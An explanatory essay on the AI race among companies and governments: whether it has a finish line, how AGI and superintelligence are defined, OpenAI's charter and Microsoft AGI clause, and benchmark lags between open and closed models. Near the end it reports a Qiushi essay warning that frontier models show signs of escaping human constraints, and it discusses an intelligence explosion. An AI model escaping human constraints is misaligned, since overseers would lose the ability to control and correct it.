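# What the AI race is for: frontier capability, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

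## Two ideas of a race, and the terms they use

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to develop the most capable artificial intelligence. The word "race" covers two different contests. One is a race for position, in which competitors try to be ahead and the contest never ends, because rivals will overtake anyone who stops. The other is a race to a finish line, in which the first to arrive gains a lasting advantage that later arrivals do not get. It matters a good deal which race a competitor believes it is in, because a month's delay would lose it roughly a month's lead in the first but could lose it the lasting advantage in the second.

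As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Meta competes with them. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The best Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, trail the American leaders by some months. The American and Chinese governments also have an interest in AI, because both expect it to bring economic and military power.

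### A lead and a finish line

Arms races are usually races for position. From the late 1890s Germany enlarged its navy, Britain answered with more battleships, and the rivalry lasted until war broke out in 1914. Neither country could have won for good by reaching a certain number of ships. The best-known part of the space race did have a finish line, and that contest was over once American astronauts had stood on the Moon.

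The race for frontier capability, the highest level of ability that any AI system has at a given time, is like the battleship race. The frontier moves whenever someone builds a better system, so a company can lead for a while but can never finish the race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the whole AI competition is of this kind. They point out that the leading laboratories change places in the rankings almost monthly, and that know-how leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which does extra computation on a problem before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

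Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. The leaders in stealth aircraft and in the lithography used to make the most advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades because they rely on factories, capital and craft knowledge that outsiders cannot get from a published paper. Arbel and Tokson also attribute much of the American lead in AI before o1 to access to chips and money. The argument from leakage is therefore stronger for algorithms than for hardware.

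Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, belongs to the second picture. It means, roughly, AI that matches human competence across most or all cognitive tasks, and in principle a system has either reached that level or not. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, talk of a race also suggests a winner, a loser and perhaps a decisive edge for the winner. So anyone who treats AGI as a finish line, and not just a fixed level, must believe that arriving first brings something that a rival arriving a year later cannot get.

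In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the most extreme version of that prize a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition of the term, a lead in technology and other areas large enough for complete world domination. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, models an economic counterpart. It follows two competing economies and the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware. Imitation and the slow pace of investment work against this feedback. Two patterns kept appearing across thousands of simulation runs: the follower caught up, or the feedback passed a threshold and even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. These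 results hold only under the generous assumptions that AGI can replace human labor perfectly and that its owners can deploy it reliably without misuse or loss of control.

The argument that the race has a finish line rests largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. If the gains compound, the first company whose AI can do AI research might gain a permanent lead. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the gains would compound for long. They argue that returns to research usually diminish and that shortages of hardware and electricity would hold the leader back while its rivals entered the same cycle. In Sytsma's simulations, self-reinforcing gains in AI capability were enough to produce lasting dominance, but learning from use and reinvesting the proceeds could also produce it. So a race for position might leave one side permanently ahead even if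 nobody reaches a finish line.

### Generality and performance

Being at the frontier is a different achievement from being general. The standard way to separate them comes from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), in which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted AI systems into levels by performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold", as quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

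A pocket calculator has very high performance and almost no generality. It multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it can do little else. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. Programs that predict how proteins fold are also savants, although they are vastly more complicated than a calculator, so complexity, like performance, does not imply generality.

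Early language models, by contrast, could do many tasks but did them poorly. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a program trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. GPT-2 could also answer questions about a passage, translate and summarize without being trained for those tasks, but specialized systems beat it at all of them. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to, it scored about 71 percent, while people score at least 92 percent. Its stories also sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

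GPT-3, the next model in the series, can be compared directly with the calculator. In the experiments behind *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), researchers showed the model some worked examples and then gave it new problems. It got every two-digit addition right, 80 percent of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and no more than a tenth of five-digit ones. Any calculator would have got them all right. Yet the same model, with no retraining, correctly answered 65 percent of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, on which the average applicant had scored 57 percent. Readers could tell its short news articles from human ones only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. It could also use an invented word in a sentence when given the definition, though it could not spell words backwards.

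"General but weak" is therefore only a rough description of GPT-3, which was better than the average applicant at analogies but worse than a schoolchild at sums. Newer systems are more strikingly uneven, performing far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Researchers call this a jagged profile.

The two dimensions are separate, but a judgment about generality depends on where one sets the bar for performance. If a system need only produce a passable attempt, GPT-3 was already very general. If it must match a competent adult, the range of tasks shrinks to a handful. This probably explains some of the disagreement about whether AGI already exists, a claim that prominent computer scientists have made for text-generating language models, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

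### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, an essay about arms races that Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote in 1997 as a draft for a talk. Most of it concerns assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Gubrud feared that assemblers would let states multiply their arsenals within days, and he thought that advanced AI could have much the same effect. He wrote that people limit industrial production and military operations because they get tired, make mistakes, and resist being sent into senseless wars. A machine that could replace the human brain, he argued, would remove that limit.

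His definition follows from this worry. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that equal or exceed the brain "in complexity and speed", can pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and could do almost any job in industry or the military that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an airplane, analyzing intelligence and planning a battle. The systems had to be able to take over the work, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble the brain. This criterion is similar to OpenAI's later definition, which is based on economically valuable work.

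Gubrud also considered both ideas of a race, though he applied them to nanotechnology. He thought it unlikely that any nation would gain a decisive lead, but he still expected an arms race because each state would fear that a rival might. If that reasoning applies to AI, competitors could act as though there were a finish line even if no one has shown that one exists.

The essay had little influence on the vocabulary of AI research. The term spread from a second, independent coinage. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on powerful AI with broad capabilities "at the human level and beyond". Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell,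 Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) dates this coinage to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so".

Goertzel had reservations about the phrase "artificial general intelligence". "General intelligence" recalled the *g* factor, the common ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He also thought generality could only be a matter of degree, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. But he liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil used, implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

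Legg suggested a name for the book's subject, broad ability at the human level or above. The book's own definition, as quoted by Burnell and colleagues, describes systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems unknown when their makers built them. Unlike Gubrud's definition, it does not compare machines with the brain or list jobs, and its standard is adapting to the unfamiliar rather than replacing people. A machine could plausibly meet one definition and fail the other, for instance by doing most existing office work competently while learning little from new experience.

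### From AGI to superintelligence

Legg has since co-written a plainer definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report of which he is the last-named author, uses AGI for a system about as intelligent as a single person, meaning one that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. According to the report, the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already surpass people in many respects. It will differ from those models by also being able to do the tasks where they still fall short.

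Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that far surpasses people across virtually all cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any person, does not qualify because it only plays Go. Genewein and colleagues set a very high standard. Their ASI would reliably outperform, and finish sooner than, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because better tools make people more capable, which raises any standard based on human performance. Without a fixed date, people could in theory match any ASI by first building one and then using it.

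Genewein and colleagues describe recursive self-improvement as one route from AGI to ASI. AI that speeds up AI research yields systems that are better, faster or cheaper to run, and more copies of them can then work on the next round. This can start before research is fully automated. A model that produces or selects training data for its successor is already a mild case. In the strong case, an intelligence explosion, each round speeds up the next so much that progress accelerates sharply. The loop could also fade out early, because training runs and experiments take time, chips and energy even for a very capable researcher.

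Takeoff speed is the time between a human-level milestone and a superhuman one, and both milestones need to be stated. Suppose two people start counting when an AI equals the median person. One stops when an AI beats every individual expert, and the other stops when an AI beats the ten-year effort of a whole research field. The first may report a fast takeoff and the second a slow one, even if they agree about everything that happened.

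In 1997 Gubrud wrote that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", since a machine does not tire, has immediate access to databases and can be copied without first needing a twenty-year education. He also expected AI to develop in unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". If he was right, there may be no clear moment at which AI equals people, and nobody could tell at the time that a race to AGI had been won. The two pictures of the race may describe different contests or only different stages of one, depending on what the competitors are racing for, what AGI means and what would follow it.

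## What companies and governments say they are racing toward

OpenAI has tied itself more closely to the term AGI than any other company in the race. It centered its charter, and later a contract worth billions of dollars, on the term. In the April 2018 charter, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

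That document describes both kinds of race. OpenAI wrote that advocacy would not be enough and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which commits it to a race for position. It also worried that the last stretch before AGI might become a race too fast for safety precautions. So it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The promise only makes sense if the race has an end, and it requires somebody to judge how near a rival is to that end. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

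OpenAI has since described the milestone in several other ways. In OpenAI's (2019) announcement of Microsoft's first investment, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that an AGI would master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. He compared it to "a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". In a court filing against Elon Musk, another co-founder, OpenAI (2025) described it as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", without specifying the tasks.

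These are different targets. A system that did most jobs slightly better than the people who do them now would satisfy the charter without being a world expert in anything. A system with expert knowledge of every science might still be unable to run a shop for a month. These differences mattered because, for almost seven years, money depended on the definition.

### The Microsoft contract

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI needed the money for computing power but did not want to raise it by becoming a product company, so it agreed to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It used the charter's definition of AGI almost word for word, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

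Microsoft's intellectual property licenses and other commercial terms with OpenAI covered only technology that came before AGI. The six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. The clause was meant to keep an investor from owning a technology that OpenAI expected to be the most important in human history. But it also let OpenAI end much of Microsoft's benefit from the contract by announcing that it had met a standard nobody knew how to measure.

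In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a profit threshold to their definition of AGI. The programmer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that, under an undisclosed agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to the older definition, so a system would also have had to outperform people at most valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

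A profit threshold is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it measures commercial success rather than capability. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody took that as a sign of general intelligence. Conversely, a system that matched people at everything might earn little if several rivals sold equally good ones. The threshold also still required judgment, because the test was whether OpenAI's systems *could* generate the profits, and someone would have had to forecast that.

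One of The Information's sources also said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If that is right, Microsoft would have lost much less from an AGI declaration by then than public descriptions of the clause implied.

The next version came on October 28, 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and Microsoft took a stake of about 27 percent. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, counts the panel requirement as a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one high-performing model. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI.

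A finding by the panel that AGI had been reached would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, reportedly about 20 percent of revenue, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The companies had not made clear how the panel would work or which definition of AGI it would apply. The new agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. Those limits were far above the scale of the systems used to train the leading models of the day.

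In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process were still unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again, and OpenAI's (2026) announcement does not contain the term AGI.

| Subject | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
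| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Sale through other cloud companies | Access for other firms' software only through Microsoft's cloud until AGI | Any product through any cloud |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | No AGI condition announced |

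The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone. The companies said they wanted simplicity and certainty, which is believable. Fixed dates and a cap let both companies and their investors work out what they would owe or receive, which they couldn't do under a clause that depended on the opinion of a panel with no published definition of AGI.

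Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had restated the company's aims the day before the new terms appeared. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, but describes the goal as getting "truly general AI" to as many people as possible. It uses the term AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the shorter charter. Altman also did not repeat the promise to stop competing with a rival that was about to succeed. He wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

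### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organizations. Brockman, by then the company's president, told reporters that people might eventually look back on the model as the arrival of AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think we're there." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) presents this as Brockman's personal belief, and he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified.

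When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman made no formal announcement. He answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in The New Stack that he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The press had to supply a definition. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) used the charter's wording about economically valuable work, while Constantin used the definition about systems generally smarter than humans. The two articles covered the same briefing but described different milestones that OpenAI might have reached.

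Altman had told a podcast only days before that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes (2026), in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*. That page is an automated blog based on a Guardian article, so the quotations are second-hand. Huxiu's *OpenAI正式发布GPT-6 Astra模型，限量开放* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, adds that Altman was more worried about the arrival of superintelligence. Altman and Brockman may not have disagreed by much. Brockman himself had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and someone can believe that a system deserves to be called AGI while also thinking that the term conveys very little.

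Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", Revell (2026) reported on September 8 in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, and another 400,000 were on the way. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'* noted that Huang had made such a declaration before, and suggested that he was trying to sell the next generation of chips.

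Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, replied to Huang by pointing to a test he had proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It consists of ten different tasks, from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Marcus had said in advance that he would count success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. Few people could do eight of the ten, so a system could fail the test and still satisfy a definition based on the median human.

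AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The society, which represents researchers in the field, also noted that it was unclear which system the claims concerned. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had generated the proposed proof and that Astra had only helped to formalize and check it. A company's models may together be able to do things that no single one of them can. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that specialists in Australia also disputed the claim that the AGI era had begun.

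OpenAI became willing to talk about having reached AGI only after it no longer had to prove the claim to anyone, which affects how much weight to give Brockman's words. Had he made the same statement formally in March 2026, it would have started an expert review of the claim, and Microsoft would have stood to lose revenue, exclusivity and access to research. By September, the statement had none of these consequences. Astra may still have been a large enough advance to justify the change of language, since OpenAI called it a "generational leap".

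### The other companies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI", which he called imprecise and too loaded with science fiction in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which could use a computer as a remote employee does and work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. The computers used to train it could then run millions of copies, each thinking perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In March 2025 Anthropic advised the White House to expect such systems by late 2026 or early 2027.

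This is a much higher bar than the median human, which Genewein and colleagues use to define AGI. Millions of fast, cooperating Nobel-level researchers might come close to their standard for superintelligence. The reason Anthropic has given for competing is safety research, not a prize. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it argued that some of this research is possible only on the most capable models, so a company that wants to do it has to stay near the frontier. OpenAI's charter contains much the same argument. Both companies therefore cite safety as a reason to race, although their safety statements also treat the race as a danger.

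Google DeepMind's stated mission, to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, does not specify a level of ability, but its research publications do. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) describes AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The technical paper published with it focused on systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The laboratory's 2026 report, by Genewein and colleagues, lowered the reference point to the median person. Whether AGI has arrived could therefore depend on which of these definitions one uses.

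In the technical report on its V3 model (2024), DeepSeek called AGI its ultimate goal and described the open release of its models as its chosen route to that goal. It did not say how it would recognize AGI.

Several companies have made superintelligence their goal. The clearest example is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded with two colleagues in June 2024. They announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and promised that neither management overhead nor product cycles would distract them. The company did not plan to sell anything before reaching that goal. The founders said they would raise capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but did not define superintelligence.

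Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's cloud computing conference in September 2025 that AGI now seemed certain but was only a beginning, and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. He described a sequence in which AI first learns from people, then acts for them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them.

Meta and Microsoft both add an adjective to "superintelligence". In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own. He contrasted this individual control with the approach of companies that, in his account, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally toward automating all valuable work, leaving people to live on handouts from its output. His examples of what personal superintelligence could do were helping people reach their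 goals, create things, be better friends and grow. A good assistant far short of superhuman ability could do some of that.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025, the week after Microsoft won the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI. He described very advanced AI that serves people and stays within limits, rather than an unbounded, highly autonomous system. His examples included medical diagnosis, clean energy and a personal companion. He also rejected the idea of a race to AGI. Some of what he described would not count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires high autonomy. A system that was superhuman only in medicine would also lack the generality that superintelligence usually implies.

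xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, took as its purpose to understand the true nature of the universe. That would presumably require a very capable machine, but it is a question for the machine to answer, and the statement sets no level of intelligence at which the company would have succeeded.

These documents are a poor basis for ranking the companies by ambition. Amodei's "powerful AI" is more demanding than some uses of "superintelligence", and Zuckerberg's memo contains no standard that an outsider could apply. The companies differ much more clearly over what the technology is for and who should control it.

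### The United States government

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body that can only make recommendations to Congress, called for a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The program was first on its list of recommendations and would be modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The comparison implies a finish line, since the United States had the bomb in 1945 and no other country did until 1949.

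The Trump administration's plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, which it compares to the space race. It says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. Unlike the Moon landing, which was a single event, having the largest ecosystem is a lead that a country can lose. Most of the plan's measures serve this goal, and they would make sense even to an official who thought AGI was impossible. They aim to remove regulations, speed up the construction of data centers and power supplies, and persuade allies to buy American chips, models and software as a package.

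On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), explained that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. That definition, from a 2020 federal law, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, so it can include software that recommends films. Also on September 29, Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

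An American official who now speaks of leading the world in Super Intelligence may mean machines far beyond human ability or AI in general, and readers have to work out which from the rest of the document. The order applies the name to technology that already exists, so it is weak evidence that the United States has adopted superintelligence as a goal.

### China

China's official plans mostly concern the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" initiative to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The guidelines call for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, and for China to have entered an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. China could meet all of these targets with the best AI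 available when it set them.

Whether China is also racing to AGI is disputed. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, questioned the idea and warned that American talk of a contest for superintelligence could help create one. At an April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, Xi Jinping called for AI development strongly oriented toward applications. His call and China's emphasis on adoption support Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts.

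There is evidence on the other side, although some of it depends on translation. After a meeting in April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence. The term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would include an ordinary chatbot, so the English translation "AGI" is more specific than the original.

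William Hannas and colleagues (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, make a stronger case in *Wuhan's AI Development*. They describe a program to put AI into the factories, services and administration of one large city. They argue that systems that learn from real surroundings could lead to AGI with less reliance on ever larger language models. If they are right, a plan for applying AI across the economy could also be a plan for AGI, and the adoption targets would not be evidence against a race. But the argument shows only that the two aims are compatible, not that the leadership holds both.

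Part of the disagreement is over whether "China" means its companies or its government. DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they are trying to build AGI or something beyond it, while the State Council has set targets for how widely people use AI. Treating the companies' aims as state policy would be a mistake, as would attributing Sutskever's aims to the White House. The Chinese government does, however, have more power to direct its companies than the US government has.

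In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

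The essay makes it harder to argue that people close to the Chinese leadership regard superintelligence as an American fantasy, but it does not show whether they want to build it. A government that believed in an intelligence explosion might try to build superintelligence first or to stop anyone from building it, and an essay about governance fits the second aim better. Unlike the AI Plus guidelines, the essay also assigns no targets to any ministry.

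### What the speakers stand to gain

Investors are one audience for these declarations. Safe Superintelligence had no product when it started, so investors could assess little beyond its goal and its founders' reputations. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to companies that expect larger training runs to improve their models. Both Safe Superintelligence and Huang may be sincere, but they would have a financial reason to say much the same thing even if they were not.

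A large ambition also attracts researchers, who can usually choose where they work. Zuckerberg published his memo while hiring for a new superintelligence laboratory, and few of the people he wanted would have moved there just to improve advertising. Brockman's phrase "mission concept" fits here, because a mission can hold a workforce together even if people disagree about when it will be complete.

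Companies can use the same race to support different requests to governments. In October 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to have the United States build 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year, warning that the country might otherwise fall behind China. China had added 429 gigawatts in the previous year and the United States 51, according to Nolan's article. Anthropic also used its forecast of powerful AI to ask for more electricity, along with stricter controls on chip exports and government testing of models. Companies have a reason to emphasize a rival's progress when they warn officials that the rival is close behind, and to emphasize the danger when they ask for controls.

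Declarations are better evidence when the speaker has something to lose by making them. The Microsoft contract is therefore better evidence than the charter or the press briefing, because lawyers on both sides expected their companies to be bound by it. Still, Microsoft's insistence on a panel, and on rights to models built after AGI, might mean that it expected AGI before 2032, or equally that it expected OpenAI to claim AGI by then. A company would want protection against a premature announcement even if it thought AGI was fifty years away.

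Statements that go against the speaker's own interest also deserve some weight. Altman had raised a great deal of money for OpenAI, whose mission is AGI, so he had little to gain from calling the term "AGI" irrelevant, unless he wanted to shift attention to superintelligence or avoid a debate about whether OpenAI had succeeded.

The stated goals may still be sincere. Sutskever, Amodei and Altman all talked about very capable AI before it was a large business, and people who build a company around an idea often believe in it. But a company could believe in AGI in either kind of race. One that expected the first company to reach AGI to win permanently could publish the same mission statement as one that only feared losing customers to a better model next month. They would differ in what they would give up to reach AGI sooner, such as revenue from existing products or time for safety testing.

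## How competitors behave: the lead over rivals as the goal

A company's conduct may show which race it believes it is in, because spending money and giving up sales are harder to fake than a mission statement. The conduct most visible to outsiders is the competition for first place in public rankings of AI models.

### Measuring a lead

AI capability has no natural unit, so testers combine the results of many tests into one index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one of the best known, the company's Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In one test, models do tasks from a simulated multi-week business project with thousands of files to consult. In another, they change the code of real open-source programs, and a change that fails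 any essential check scores zero.

The testers keep revising the index, so scores from different versions are not strictly comparable. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. In August, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 63 points, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade the answers, and scores rose slightly. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June. By mid-August it had 53, level with DeepSeek's V4 Pro (Willison, 2026). Regrading probably accounts for the two-point rise, which equals a fifth of GLM-5.2's remaining 10-point gap to Claude Opus 5.

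The research group Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index, or ECI, by estimating the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models together, which lets it compare models that took different tests. Epoch also gives an uncertainty range for each score.

A gap in points means little to most people, so analysts convert it into months. They count the months from when a leading model first reached the follower's score to the follower's release. They usually compare closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, with open-weight models, which people can download. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

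Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, 2026, with an ECI of 151.6, about six points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on November 18, 2025, with a score of 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind. But Epoch's range for Kimi runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If Kimi's true score is at the low end, OpenAI's GPT-5 had already beaten it in August 2025, more than eight months earlier. If it is at the high end, Kimi was ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro. The lag for a single model is therefore a rough estimate, and an average across models is more reliable.

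In May 2026 Epoch AI put the open models' average lag since January at four months, or eight points. An earlier version of its analysis had found three months and about seven points, so the open models were keeping pace but not catching up. The lag is similar on the Intelligence Index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, although it was nine points below Claude Fable 5, the leading model at the time.

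The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026) put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October, and at about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. The UK's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months for cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These differences support Lambert's objection in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that a single number doesn't show which capabilities the models have.

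The gap between open and closed models differs slightly from the gap between China and the United States. OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on August 5, 2025, and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Their scores differ by nine points, and since one company made both, the difference reflects what OpenAI chose to release openly. The two gaps match more closely for China because its strongest models have mostly been open. For example, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored lower than the open Kimi K2.6 in the same spring.

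Chinese developers have also stayed close with far less computing power. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, and came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Following evidently takes less computation than leading, which fits Arbel and Tokson's argument that know-how leaks.

### Releases and spending

Among the American companies, first place changes hands quickly. Each model below scored higher on Epoch's index than the one above it.

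| Release date | Model | Company | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.3 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
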